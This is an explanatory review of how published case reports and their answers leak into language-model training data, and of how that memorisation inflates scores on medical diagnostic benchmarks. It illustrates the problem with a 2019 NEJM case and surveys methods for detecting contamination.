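# Memorised cases in medical AI benchmarks and testing on cases published after the training cutoff

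## Medical case benchmarks and how published answers enter training data

A medical case benchmark is a collection of patient histories with known diagnoses, which researchers use to test how well an AI system diagnoses disease. The systems tested are now mostly large language models, which learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of existing text, much of it from the web. The histories usually come from case reports, which are published accounts of individual patients that normally include the doctors' final diagnosis.

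Case reports are convenient for testing medical AI because they include the diagnosis. But a model may have read the report in training, so a correct answer may be recall and reveal little about its reasoning. Many evaluators therefore look for cases published after the model's training data ended, though these are few, and newer models may soon be trained on them.

### One case, from presentation to answer key

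The best-known test cases are clinicopathological conferences (CPCs), hard cases from Massachusetts General Hospital that the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) publishes with an expert's reasoning and the confirmed diagnosis. *An AI System With Detailed Diagnostic Reasoning Makes Its Case* (Caruso) traces the format to the late 1800s, when physicians at the hospital began teaching from patients' histories. The pathologist Richard Cabot made it part of Harvard's medical curriculum in 1900, and NEJM has published the conferences since 1923. The series is still running, and in July 2026 *Case 20-2026* (Ahonkhai, Heller and Schrader, 2026) presented a 38-year-old man with abdominal pain.

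Developers have tested diagnostic programs on these cases for almost as long as such programs have existed. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, trace the practice to a 1959 article in *Science* by Ledley and Lusted, who argued that complex cases were the right test for medical computing. Developers then used the CPCs to test programs that calculated disease probabilities, systems of hand-written rules, symptom checkers and, most recently, language models. In October 2025 NEJM printed an AI system's diagnosis beside a human expert's for the first time.

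A 2019 conference illustrates the format. *Case 4-2019* (Shields, Scheid and colleagues, 2019) describes an 18-year-old professional athlete with fevers, abdominal pain and blood in his stools. The opening account, headed "Presentation of Case", covers three weeks and three hospitals. A first CT scan looked normal. An MRI scan at the second hospital showed mildly swollen loops of bowel and little else. At Massachusetts General, the first reading of another CT scan again found nothing acute, but the patient's temperature rose above 40°C and bacteria grew from his blood. The account ends with the words "A diagnostic test was performed."

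Next a radiologist, Theodore Pierce, reports that a second look at the scan showed a possible small pocket of air between the lower bowel and the right common iliac artery, a large vessel in the pelvis. Helen Shields, the invited expert, then works through a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings. Her list has eleven headings, including appendicitis, Crohn's disease and colon cancer, and she settles on perforation of the bowel by a foreign body. She adds that she would ask the patient about fish bones, chicken wings and sandwiches held together with toothpicks. The patient's doctors then reveal that the test, a colonoscopy, had found a 5-centimetre wooden toothpick, one end of which had eroded the wall of the colon. The article closes with a "Final Diagnosis" of perforation by a toothpick, with a fistula (an abnormal channel) to the artery.

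Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, turned this format into a benchmark called CPC-Bench. In its diagnosis task, a model receives the text of "Presentation of Case" and must return a ranked list of ten diagnoses. The answer key is the final diagnosis. The task uses all 377 CPCs from January 2015 to February 2025 that contain a "Differential Diagnosis" section, and Case 4-2019 meets these criteria. The model therefore receives the athlete's story up to the unnamed test. If the input is strictly the "Presentation of Case" section, it also leaves out Pierce's second look at the scan, which has its own heading, so the model would have less information than Shields had.

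### How evaluators score the answers

First-choice accuracy, or top-1 accuracy, is the share of cases in which the model lists the correct diagnosis first. Looser measures count a case as solved if the correct diagnosis appears anywhere on the list, or in the first three or ten places. If a model listed Crohn's disease first for the athlete and the correct diagnosis, a swallowed foreign body, fourth, the case would count as wrong under top-1 accuracy but right under top-10 accuracy.

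A model's score can double if a correct diagnosis anywhere in its list counts, rather than only its first. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, tested Google's diagnostic model AMIE on 302 CPCs. It put the correct diagnosis first in 29 per cent and in its top ten in 59 per cent. For OpenAI's o1-preview, Brodeur and colleagues report 52 per cent and 78 per cent on a different set of 143 CPCs. Ríos-Hoyo, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid*, tested GPT-4 on 75 cases from the same hospital. Its first diagnosis was correct in 22 per cent, and one of its first three was correct in 42 per cent. Perets, Ben Shoham and colleagues (2025), in *CUPCase*, later cited the 42 per cent as GPT-4's success rate on the first attempt, almost twice the actual figure.

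List length also affects accuracy, since a longer list is more likely to contain the answer. In the study by Ríos-Hoyo and colleagues, GPT-3.5 gave 30 diagnoses per case on average, while the human discussants gave about 17. McDuff and colleagues checked for this effect by counting only as many of AMIE's diagnoses as the clinician had given for the same case. AMIE's accuracy stayed at 59 per cent, so the extra entries had not raised it.

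Graders then have to decide which answers count as correct. Shields wrote "foreign body" where the final diagnosis has "toothpick", and graders could reasonably differ over whether that is exact or only very close. Brodeur and colleagues used the Bond score, which runs from 0 for a list with nothing near the target to 5 for a list that contains the exact diagnosis. Their two physicians agreed on 120 of the 143 cases and settled the others by discussion. Buckley and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4.1, to grade the lists, and its grades matched physicians' on 86 per cent of 1,467 lists. With that much disagreement, a gap of a few points between two models means little if different people or programs did the grading.

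Earlier evaluations of medical AI relied on questions like those in licensing exams, usually multiple choice. McDuff and colleagues call these a natural starting point but say they do not measure usefulness in the difficult cases that trained physicians face. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *When Cases Get Rare* that exam-style questions mostly test recall of medical knowledge. The answer options also help the model. When Perets and colleagues gave thirteen models a set of case reports with four possible diagnoses each, the weakest model chose correctly 77 per cent of the time and the best 88 per cent. In a case with a free-text answer, the model has no options to choose from and must reach a diagnosis from a long and untidy set of findings. It can still rely on recall, though, because each published case has one published answer, which a model can learn just as it can learn a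 textbook fact.

### Where the cases come from

NEJM publishes two of the most popular series, the CPCs and the Image Challenge. Each Image Challenge case is a multiple-choice question about a clinical photograph or scan. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology study, gives the usual reasons for choosing the Image Challenge: experts curate the cases, and many earlier evaluations used them. It also acknowledges that GPT-4 may have trained on some of the cases.

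Open-access journals offer far more case reports, many of them in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. These reports are harder to split than a CPC because the diagnosis can appear partway through. To build CUPCase, Perets and colleagues took 3,562 reports from one journal and had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, delete the diagnosis and everything that followed from it. They checked 35 of the edited reports by hand, and five still named the diagnosis. After a second round of deletion, none in another sample of 35 did, but with a sample that small, several per cent of the full set could still name it.

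Lee and colleagues built OGCaReBench from 53,617 open-access case reports. They dropped those from 2022 or earlier and those with more than three citations, reasoning that a recent, little-cited case is probably still unusual. They sampled 1,500 of the remaining 28,219 reports, used GPT-5.2 to extract questions and answers, altered the patients' details, and kept the 639 questions that physicians rated as realistic and correctly answered. Some questions are about the next test or treatment instead of a diagnosis. Larger sets include MedCaseReasoning, with 14,489 cases, and RareArena, with about 50,000, but Lee and colleagues note that experts had annotated only 100 cases in each.

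Medical specialties have their own case collections. *Benchmarking the diagnostic performance of open source LLMs* uses reports from Eurorad, a library of radiology cases, and *"This Is a Quiz" Premise Input* uses the "Case of the Week" on the website of the American Journal of Neuroradiology. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)* uses cases from textbooks and casebooks.

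| Type of source | Collection | Size | Dates of the cases | Described in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM | CPCs | 7,102 cases | 1923 to 2025 | Buckley and colleagues |
| NEJM | Image Challenge | 1,021 cases | 2005 to 2025 | Buckley and colleagues |
| Open-access reports | CUPCase | 3,562 cases | 2012 to 2020 | Perets and colleagues |
| Open-access reports | OGCaReBench | 639 questions | 2023 onwards | Lee and colleagues |
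| Specialist library | Eurorad | 1,933 cases | not given | *Benchmarking the diagnostic performance of open source LLMs* |
| Specialist quiz | Neuroradiology "Case of the Week" | 150 cases | 2021 to 2024 | *"This Is a Quiz" Premise Input* |
| Textbooks | AUDIOLOGYBENCH | 67 cases | 2020 to 2023 | *Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)* |

Authors write published case reports once they know the diagnosis, and *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* points out that the wording may foreshadow it. This is also a weakness for cases outside a model's training data, because the model can still use the hints.

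### Routes from the published case to the training data

Contamination is the presence of test material, or of text that gives away its answers, in a model's training data. Some definitions are narrower. *A systematic evaluation of in-context learning in large language models*, a paper on antibodies, refers only to exposure to the test set itself. The wider definition suits published cases better, because a news story can reveal a diagnosis without quoting the case report. Memorisation means that the model has stored specific training text, or its answer, and can recall it when tested. Contamination makes memorisation possible but not certain, since a model may train on a text and retain nothing usable from it.

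A model's training cutoff is the date after which its main training data contains little or nothing, according to its developer. Brodeur and colleagues give October 2023 as the cutoff for o1-preview. A post-cutoff case is one first published after the training cutoff of the model being tested, so a case can be post-cutoff for one model but not for its successor.

The toothpick case came out almost five years before o1-preview's cutoff, and its answer spread quickly. NEJM's course page for Case 4-2019 gives the patient's age, sex and two symptoms, but not the diagnosis. The New York Times covered the case on 30 January 2019, the day the NEJM article appeared online. The newspaper's headline gave the answer, and a free government web page repeats it, the National Library of Medicine's *He Swallowed a Toothpick. It Could Have Killed Him* (2019). Live Science (2019) mentioned the patient's age,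 his profession and the toothpick in its first few lines. Within a week, Advisory Board's *An 18-year-old was on the verge of death. The culprit?* (2019) had summarised the newspaper's report for health-care managers.

Teaching material adds further copies. MEDizzy Journal's *Is An Ingested Toothpick a Health Hazard?* retells the colonoscopy and the surgery, including the length of artery the surgeons removed. Other cases appear in quizzes. Doctordle (2025), an online guessing game, keeps a public archive that includes a case from NEJM's editors, and offers AI-generated summaries of the diagnoses.

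A complete copy of the report by Shields and colleagues, stamped "For personal use only", is also on the website of an Iranian university. Abstracts and index entries are a less obvious route into training data. A CPC has no ordinary abstract, so some databases use the opening of the article instead. Loma Linda University's record for Shields and colleagues reproduces the first lines of the presentation. Buckley and colleagues found NEJM case presentations in OpenAlex, an open index of research papers, and had to exclude them from the database that their own diagnostic system searched. The opening of a presentation gives the question without the answer, but the abstract of an ordinary case report often gives both, and sometimes the title is enough to reveal the answer. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Case report and literature review*, put "orally ingested toothpick" in the title of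 their report on a 44-year-old man.

That article also shows how later papers restate old answers. It pools 59 earlier reports on 68 patients who had swallowed toothpicks, repeating in one place what had been scattered across dozens of journals. Answers can also enter training data when benchmark makers release them with the questions. Buckley and colleagues plan a public set of 100 CPCs and are keeping a larger set private.

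A paywall does little to prevent this. It restricts access to the article itself, but the diagnosis is short enough for any subscriber to repeat, and journalists, teachers and reviewers have good reasons to do so. A model also doesn't need the whole article to connect the question to the answer. The first sentence of the athlete's case presentation gives his age, sex and profession, and the free news coverage gives the same details and also mentions the toothpick.

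All this shows that published answers could have entered training data, but not that a particular model trained on a particular page, because developers seldom publish what they trained on. Buckley and colleagues say only that the training data may include some CPCs along with their answers, and the Eurorad study also could not rule out contamination. Measuring how much the benchmark cases overlap with the training data requires separate tests.

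### Knowing the disease and recalling the patient

A model that has read thousands of case reports ought to diagnose better, and a test score can legitimately reflect this. Valiyeva, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Gastrointestinal bleeding as a result of entero-iliac fistula*, describe another patient, a 77-year-old man in whom a swallowed toothpick had also pierced the lower colon and reached an artery on the right side of the pelvis. A reader can learn from their report that toothpicks can do this, that patients often don't remember swallowing one, and that scans often miss it. These facts about the injury would help with the next patient. Shields drew on the same kind of knowledge, citing thirteen earlier publications when she settled on a foreign body.

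A model could instead recall that this particular athlete had swallowed a toothpick. If it had learned to connect "18-year-old professional athlete" with "toothpick" because the words appeared together in news reports, it could give the right answer without using the fever, the scans or the blood cultures. That connection would not help it diagnose the next young athlete with abdominal pain, and might mislead it.

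A memorised answer can look identical to a reasoned one, but an answer that is too specific hints at memorisation. Nothing in the athlete's presentation mentions the iliac artery, and Shields suspected it only because of the second look at the scan. If a model named both the toothpick and the artery from the presentation alone, that would suggest it had memorised the case. Naming only the toothpick would be weaker evidence, since Zhang and colleagues count toothpicks among the most common foreign bodies found in the gut, and a well-informed model might guess one.

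Lee and colleagues deliberately chose reports that few later articles had cited. If only a handful of patients with a very rare condition have been described in print, a model's knowledge of the condition comes largely from those cases. An evaluator who tests the model on one of them may be unable to separate knowledge of the condition from recall of the case.

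## How recalling a published case changes a test score

A model can recall a published case in three ways. It can reproduce the report's wording (verbatim recall). It can have learned only to link a few distinctive findings with the diagnosis, such as "18-year-old professional athlete" with "toothpick". Or it can recall a report about another patient with a nearly identical case.

A model that has learned to link a case's findings to its diagnosis can score a point without remembering any of the wording. A model trained on many retellings of a case sees the same findings paired with the same diagnosis, but may not see any one sentence often enough to repeat it. If an evaluator then asks it to continue the original report, it may produce nothing recognisable and still give the correct diagnosis when tested. *EarlyDx* (2026), a benchmark of emergency-department diagnoses, acknowledges that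 testing a model from the outside cannot rule out exposure that shaped its answers without making it repeat text.

### Recall with and without the original wording

In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) measured how much wording and how many answers models retain. They used open models that developers had trained further on medical text, so they could compare the models' output with the training documents. In one test they gave a model the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of a training document, let it write up to 500 more, and counted how often it reproduced a run of 30 tokens from the original. Meditron-7B did so for 10.5 per cent of clinical guidelines, against 1.2 per cent for Llama 2, the general model it was built on. For full-text articles from PubMed Central, the archive that many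 case benchmarks draw on, the figures were only 0.25 and 0.18 per cent.

Another test used models fine-tuned (trained further for a narrow task) on two collections of medical exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA. The researchers removed answer options and checked whether the models could restore them. Med-Llama-3 restored 18 per cent of the missing MedMCQA options exactly, but only 0.19 per cent of its outputs contained a matching 30-token run, so a search for copied passages of that length would have missed nearly all of the restored options. Llama 3 without the medical training restored 14 per cent, so not all of the 18 per cent is memory of the fine-tuning data. Some options may be easy to guess, or the questions may have been in Llama 3's earlier training data. The difference was larger on MedQA, where Med-Llama-3 restored 15 per cent and Llama 3 restored 6.5 per cent.

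Memorised text can also survive later training. Li and colleagues found that up to 87 per cent of what Meditron-7B had memorised remained after fine-tuning on new tasks. But the models in the study have at most 70 billion parameters, and their developers trained them on narrow medical collections, so the rates may not apply to the large commercial models that now lead most benchmarks.

Recall of a nearly identical case is harder to detect, because the model may never have trained on the test case itself. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem in general reasoning and programming tests. The researchers took half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, generated new versions with the same underlying structure, and trained the open model Olmo 3 on the new versions. Its accuracy on the original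 questions rose from 66 per cent to between 86 and 88 per cent, and it rose just as much on the other half of the benchmark, for which the training data contained no new versions. Even when the researchers mixed in the new versions at a rate they estimated to be natural, accuracy on that other half was 10 to 11 points higher than after training without them.

Developers' usual filters would catch little of this. Spiesberger and colleagues found duplicates of two programming benchmarks in Olmo 3's training data, and the best single filter removed 6.5 per cent of them. What counts as a duplicate may also depend on the model. According to *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026), documents that look distinct can give a sufficiently capable model the same training signal.

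Case reports can resemble each other too. If a model's training data includes the review of 68 patients who had swallowed toothpicks, it includes many injuries similar to the athlete's, even if the athlete's own case is missing.

### A simple model of the inflated score

Suppose a model would diagnose a share A of the cases correctly without recall, and can recall the answer for a share m. Suppose also that recall always gives the right diagnosis, and that the recallable cases are no easier or harder than the rest. The model then gets all the recallable cases right and a share A of the others, so its observed score S is:

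S = m + (1 − m)A = A + m(1 − A)

Recall inflates the score by m(1 − A), which is less than m because recall adds nothing on cases the model would have solved anyway.

Suppose two hypothetical models would each solve 60 per cent of a benchmark's cases without recalling any answers. If one can recall 5 per cent of the answers and the other 25 per cent, they score 62 and 70 per cent. The second model leads by eight points on a leaderboard, although both would do equally well on new patients of the same difficulty. An evaluator who knew the share of answers a model can recall (m) could calculate its accuracy without recall (A) from its score (S) as A = (S − m)/(1 − m), but m is usually unknown.

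Recallable cases probably differ from the rest. If the model would solve a fraction a of the recallable cases unaided, the inflation becomes m(1 − a), which can be much larger or smaller than the simple formula gives. In each of the invented examples below, unaided accuracy over the whole benchmark is 60 per cent.

| Share of cases recallable (m) | Unaided accuracy on those cases (a) | Observed score |
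|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 62% |
| 25% | 60% | 70% |
| 25% | 20% | 80% |
| 25% | 90% | 62.5% |

Fame by itself only raises m, since a model is more likely to remember a widely retold case. The inflation grows fastest when the famous cases are also the hard ones. The toothpick case was both famous and hard, and journalists tend to prefer medical stories with a surprising answer. But many hard cases are obscure. A model may be unable to diagnose a rare disease unaided and also unable to recall the one little-cited report that describes it.

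The formula also ignores misleading recall, which can cost a model points.

### How much recall adds in practice

Researchers can measure the inflation directly by contaminating a model on purpose. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025), intensive training on the questions of five general benchmarks raised accuracy by 5 to 55 points, depending on the model and the benchmark. That exposure was heavy and repeated, so a model whose training data included a case in a news story and two reviews may gain far less.

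In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) looked for signs of ordinary exposure in fourteen current models, using 3,076 medical exam questions. For 2,576 of these, they showed the model only the answer choices and asked it to write the original question. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether the two matched. The strongest models, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, rebuilt 27 and 26 per cent of the questions, and the weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, rebuilt 9 per cent.

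The researchers then compared these results with the models' answers. Across the twelve models in the main analysis, average accuracy was 88.4 per cent on the questions a model could rebuild and 81.0 per cent on those it could not. When the models had to answer in their own words, without the choices, accuracy fell to 62.9 and 48.4 per cent respectively, and the gap widened from 7.4 to 14.5 percentage points.

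The researchers' checks count against treating the share of rebuilt questions as m. They had an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, examine 120 of the accepted reconstructions in two independent runs. In both runs, it classified 107 as inferable from the choices and ordinary textbook knowledge, and it found none that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. However, the models rebuilding the questions had been instructed to write a minimal question with no invented patient details, so such details were unlikely to appear. In a separate check, telling the models which collection a question came from did not help them complete its wording.

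The link with accuracy also disappears when models are compared on the same question. Models that had rebuilt a question were about as likely to answer it correctly as models that had not (odds ratio 1.07, where 1 means no difference; p = 0.43). The higher accuracy on rebuilt questions therefore seems to come from the questions themselves, some of which are easy both to answer and to guess from their options.

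GPT-5.6 Luna answered 89.8 per cent of the 2,576 questions correctly, and 88.6 per cent of those it could not rebuild. Even if recall explains the whole difference, it added only about one point to the score. The same calculation gives about three points when the questions are asked without answer choices. This estimate does not count the effect of questions that the model had memorised but failed to rebuild.

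Exam questions are only indirect evidence about case reports. A typical exam question tests a standard fact found in many textbooks, so a model can often answer it from general knowledge, and remembering the question adds little. A published case often takes an unusual course, and its answer may be very hard to reach without having read it. Recall could therefore matter more for case reports, but it could also be rarer, because popular exam questions probably circulate in many more copies than the average case report.

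Other medical studies have not found large inflation either. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) reports a negative result from a controlled audit of four image-and-text models. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave two systems the public 30 per cent of their consultation cases and kept the rest private. Both systems scored almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly lower on the private ones, and no ordinary model showed this pattern. But the researchers ran their tests within weeks of releasing the public cases, so the ordinary models had had little opportunity to train on them, and the result may not hold for cases that have been in print for ten years.

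### Which conclusions recall distorts

Most obviously, recall inflates the absolute score. The invented model above scores 70 per cent, but a hospital that expected seven correct diagnoses in every ten comparable patients would get six.

Recall affects rankings less than scores. If every model can recall the same share of cases, m, the order stays the same and the gaps between scores are multiplied by 1 − m. With m at 25 per cent, hypothetical models with unaided accuracies of 80 and 60 per cent would score 85 and 70 per cent. The order changes only when a weaker model recalls enough extra cases to overtake a stronger one. For example, a model with an unaided accuracy of 62 per cent that recalls 5 per cent of the answers would score about 64 per cent, below the model whose score rose from 60 to 70 per cent through recall.

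Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, ranked 47 public models on the original questions from four general benchmarks and again on reworded versions. The two rankings were nearly identical, with a rank correlation of 0.997 (1 means an identical order), and no model moved more than three places. The method can detect reordering, since a model that earlier researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions fell 17 places on a mathematics benchmark. However, the 47 models are older and the benchmarks are free to download, so many developers may have picked up the same copies. Access to medical cases could be less even, for instance if one developer licenses a journal's archive and another does not.

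Comparisons with physicians are more vulnerable to recall because it may raise only the model's score. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 CPCs into interactive exercises in which the model or physician starts with a summary of two or three sentences and must ask for each further finding or test. OpenAI's o3 diagnosed 78.6 per cent of the cases correctly, while 21 physicians averaged 19.9 per cent on the 56 newest. The researchers barred the physicians from searching the web, partly because the original cases are online, but such a ban cannot remove what a model has already learned in training.

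Recall is still unlikely to explain most of that gap. If o3 without recall did no better than the physicians, then by the formula it would need to recall the answers to about 73 per cent of the cases to reach its score. Most of the 56 newest cases were published after the models' training cutoffs, and the AI systems tended to do better on them than on the full set. The physicians were also at a disadvantage because they were all generalists and worked without colleagues or search engines.

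Recall can also distort the apparent benefit of a new prompt or method. Nori and colleagues built a system in which one model plays a panel of five doctors, who propose diagnoses, challenge them and monitor the cost of tests. With o3, one version reached 79.9 per cent accuracy and cut the average cost per case from $7,850 to about $2,400. Another reached 85.5 per cent at $7,184 per case. If a method leaves recall unchanged, contamination understates its benefit. When m is 25 per cent, for example, a real improvement from 60 to 65 per cent appears as a rise from 70 to 73.75. But a method may also increase recall, for example by prompting the question that reveals a case's most distinctive finding. If it raised m from 5 to 25 per cent, the score would rise from 62 to 70 with no improvement in reasoning. Nori and colleagues found that the panel's advantage held on the 56 newest cases, which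 is evidence against this explanation.

Developers can make the same mistake about training data. For *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers trained a model on 13,735 examples that included repeated copies of six benchmarks. It beat a version trained on 15,000 clean examples by 10.8 points on average, and on two of the benchmarks it also beat a version trained on 1.2 million. Anyone unaware of the copied questions might have concluded that its training examples were better chosen.

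A model that recalls the answer can also appear efficient because it requests few tests. *DDX-TRACE* (2026), a benchmark in which models request examinations step by step, gives three other possible reasons for few requests: the model may be efficient, may be stopping too early, or may be unable to think of useful ones. In one of the cases used by Nori and colleagues, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. The panel system asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the diagnosis for $795, whereas o3 alone spent $3,431 and got it wrong. The researchers plausibly credit the panel's early attention to toxins in the hospital, but a model that remembered the published case might have asked the same question.

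Recall can affect the average cost of a diagnosis more than it affects accuracy, because a model that recalls the answer orders fewer tests even on cases it would have solved anyway. Suppose a normal case costs $3,000 and a recalled one costs only the $300 that Nori and colleagues charge for a visit. If the model recalls 25 per cent of cases, the average falls to $2,325, a saving of more than a fifth that would not carry over to new patients. One version of the panel system had to diagnose from the opening summary alone, and a correct and very specific answer there would be especially strong grounds for suspecting recall.

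### Remembering similar patients

Doctors also remember earlier patients, and much of their skill may lie in noticing that a new patient resembles an old one, so it may seem unfair to mark a model down for doing the same. Some developers build systems to do this. *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (2026) describes a diagnostic agent that stores patterns of symptoms and key findings from earlier cases for later use, sometimes with the correct diagnosis and common mistakes. Li and colleagues likewise call some memorisation beneficial, such as accurate recall of guidelines and biomedical concepts. They class the restored exam options as harmful memorisation because that knowledge is specific to the dataset and does not help with other patients.

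The objection is right about memory of similar patients, which belongs in A in the formula, but it does not apply to recall of the test patient. If a doctor gave the right answer because they had read about the athlete in the newspaper, no examiner would count it as a diagnosis.

Test cases that are nearly identical to training cases are neither exact repeats nor entirely new. Spiesberger and colleagues consider the objection that developers may aim to include every common task in the training data, so it hardly matters whether a model can handle unfamiliar ones. They accept that this is a reasonable goal, but reply that evaluators should then say openly that their test items are not independent of the training data, and that filling gaps between known examples may not amount to coping with something new.

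How well a medical benchmark score predicts performance on future patients depends on whether those patients will have close matches in the literature as often as the benchmark patients do. Patients with common diseases probably will. This is more doubtful when the benchmark cases are old and unusual, because reviews and follow-up reports accumulate after a case is published, and a model tested on it today may have trained on all of them. For a new patient with an equally unusual illness, the model would have only literature published before that patient's case, so it would lack some of the help it had on the benchmark.

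## Testing whether a model has seen a case

If evaluators knew which cases a model could recall, they could leave those cases out of the score. However, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) scored 56 medical benchmarks against a checklist called MedCheck and found that 49 of them (88 per cent) failed to address contamination. A language model did the first scoring and three researchers corrected it, using only public papers, code and websites. The makers of those 49 benchmarks therefore documented no adequate check or safeguard, but some of the benchmarks may still be free of contamination.

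Chen and colleagues suggest that benchmark makers set a date cutoff for the cases and include a canary string, a unique run of characters that model developers can search for to leave a file out of training. The canary string protects only the benchmark file, not the journal articles the cases came from.

Evaluators who want to test for exposure afterwards have four main methods.

| Method | What the evaluator needs | Result | How it can mislead |
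|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the training text | The training text | A list of cases with matching passages | Misses retellings in other words |
| Completion probe | The case text and access to the model | A similarity score between the model's continuation and the original | Misses diagnoses that the model remembers without the wording |
| Asking for the journal or authors | The title and access to the model | A right or wrong name | Misses copies that lack these details; common journals are easy to guess |
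| Membership inference | The probability the model gives to each token | A score for how familiar the text looks | Confuses predictable text with familiar text |

### Searching the training text

The most direct method is to look for the case in the training data. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2024) defines a text as seen if at least one training document counts as the same text. To decide whether a document counts, evaluators can require an exact match, allow small differences, or have another language model judge.

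McDuff and colleagues used a strict rule when they tested Google's AMIE on 302 CPCs. They flagged a case if any 512-character string from its article appeared exactly in even one document that Google had used for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. For comparison, the median case presentation had 6,619 characters. They flagged 51 cases (16.9 per cent). None of these were from 2022 or 2023, probably because Google had collected most of the pretraining text by then.

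The researchers then compared AMIE's accuracy on 238 cases from before 2022 and 65 from 2022 onwards and found no substantial difference. These groups add up to 303 cases, not the reported 302. The mismatch seems to come from the case selection, in which the researchers started with 326 cases and excluded 23, leaving 303. Their yearly counts also add up to 303, so the reported total is one case short, which is too few to matter.

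On the newer cases without overlap, AMIE put the correct diagnosis first in 35.4 per cent and in its top ten in 55.4 per cent, compared with 29.2 and 59.1 per cent for the full set. The accuracy table lists 56 of these newer cases, but the percentages fit 65, so 56 is probably a misprint. The mixed result is evidence against a large effect of recall, though 65 cases may be too few to reveal a moderate one.

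Splitting the cases by date also ignores much of what the search found, since about 187 of the 238 older cases had no match either. Comparing the 51 flagged cases with all the others would be a better test of memorisation. The version that McDuff and colleagues published in *Nature* may contain this comparison under the wrong label. It adds a row for 249 cases with "partial overlap", far more than the search had flagged. The percentages in that row fit 251 cases, the number without a match. If the row describes those cases, AMIE's top-ten accuracy was 61.4 per cent on unflagged cases and a little under half on flagged ones, the opposite of what memorisation would produce. But this is an inference from rounded percentages, and only the researchers could confirm it.

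A match shows that part of the article was in the training data, but not that the diagnosis was. A library record that reproduces the opening of a CPC could produce a match without containing the diagnosis. Missing a case the model has seen is a more serious error. News stories about the athlete and the toothpick probably share no 512-character string with the NEJM article, so the search would classify the case as unseen even if the model had trained on all of those stories.

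Very few people can search a model's training data for a case. Fu and colleagues checked the ten models at the top of a public ranking in October 2024 and found that none of the developers had disclosed their training data. For most leading models, outside evaluators can only study the output.

### Completion probes

A completion probe shows a model the start of a text and checks whether it reproduces the rest. In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025) used one on VivaBench, their benchmark of 990 interactive cases built from published case reports. They gave six models the title and first sentence of each report and told them to write the second sentence word for word. One version of the prompt also named the journal.

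The researchers scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much two texts share the same words in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 1. Average scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.18. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, and naming the journal raised its average only from 0.15 to 0.18. The researchers also read the 10% of answers with the highest similarity and found no exact match. They concluded that the models were unlikely to have memorised the reports directly, even though journals had published them before the training cutoffs.

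That conclusion covers only the wording. When Gemini 2.5 Pro received all the clinical information at once, its first diagnosis was correct in 69 per cent of cases. Chiu and colleagues mention in passing that the models could have succeeded with full information because the cases were in their training data.

The VivaBench probe also gave the models little text to work from. Research reviewed by Fu and colleagues found that models reproduce more memorised text when the opening is longer. Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026) supplied longer openings in *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models*. They tested four models from OpenAI and Google on 106 teaching vignettes from a casebook for the DSM-5-TR, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses. They cut off each vignette once after the third sentence and once at the midpoint,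 and each time asked the models for the next two or three sentences word for word.

No model reproduced a sentence exactly, and average ROUGE-L scores were between 0.11 and 0.15. OpenAI's o3-pro had the lowest similarity score and also diagnosed the vignettes best, which makes it less likely that memory of the text drove the results. But the prompt told models to write a plausible continuation if they did not recognise the passage, so a model that partly remembered it could have made up a continuation instead of trying to recall the text. Developers may also train commercial models not to reproduce copyrighted books. Sarma and colleagues call the result reassuring but still list contamination among the study's limitations.

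Neither study shows what similarity score a model would get on a text it had never seen. Two unrelated case reports can share phrases such as "presented with" and "past medical history", so a similarity of 0.15 may not be evidence that the model has seen the case.

*EarlyDx* added a comparison to account for stock phrases. It probed three models with 200 hospital radiology reports, which are not published case reports but rely even more heavily on such phrases. It cut each report halfway through its findings, then compared the model's continuation with both the true ending and a randomly chosen report from the same collection. A model that writes "no pleural effusion or pneumothorax" may match the true ending word for word without having seen the report, but it will match many other reports too. The comparison with the random report shows how much similarity comes from stock phrases alone,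 and only similarity beyond that can be evidence of recall.

| Model | Longest shared run with true ending (average) | Longest shared run with random report (average) | Ten-token sequences matching true ending | Ten-token sequences matching random report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-550B | 2.9 | 1.6 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 3.2% | 0% |

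The two commercial models matched some ten-token sequences in the true endings and none in the random reports. But the longest match was only twelve tokens, which a reporting template could produce, and the samples for these two models were small. The researchers concluded that they could not show that the models had memorised the reports, but could not rule out earlier exposure to them either.

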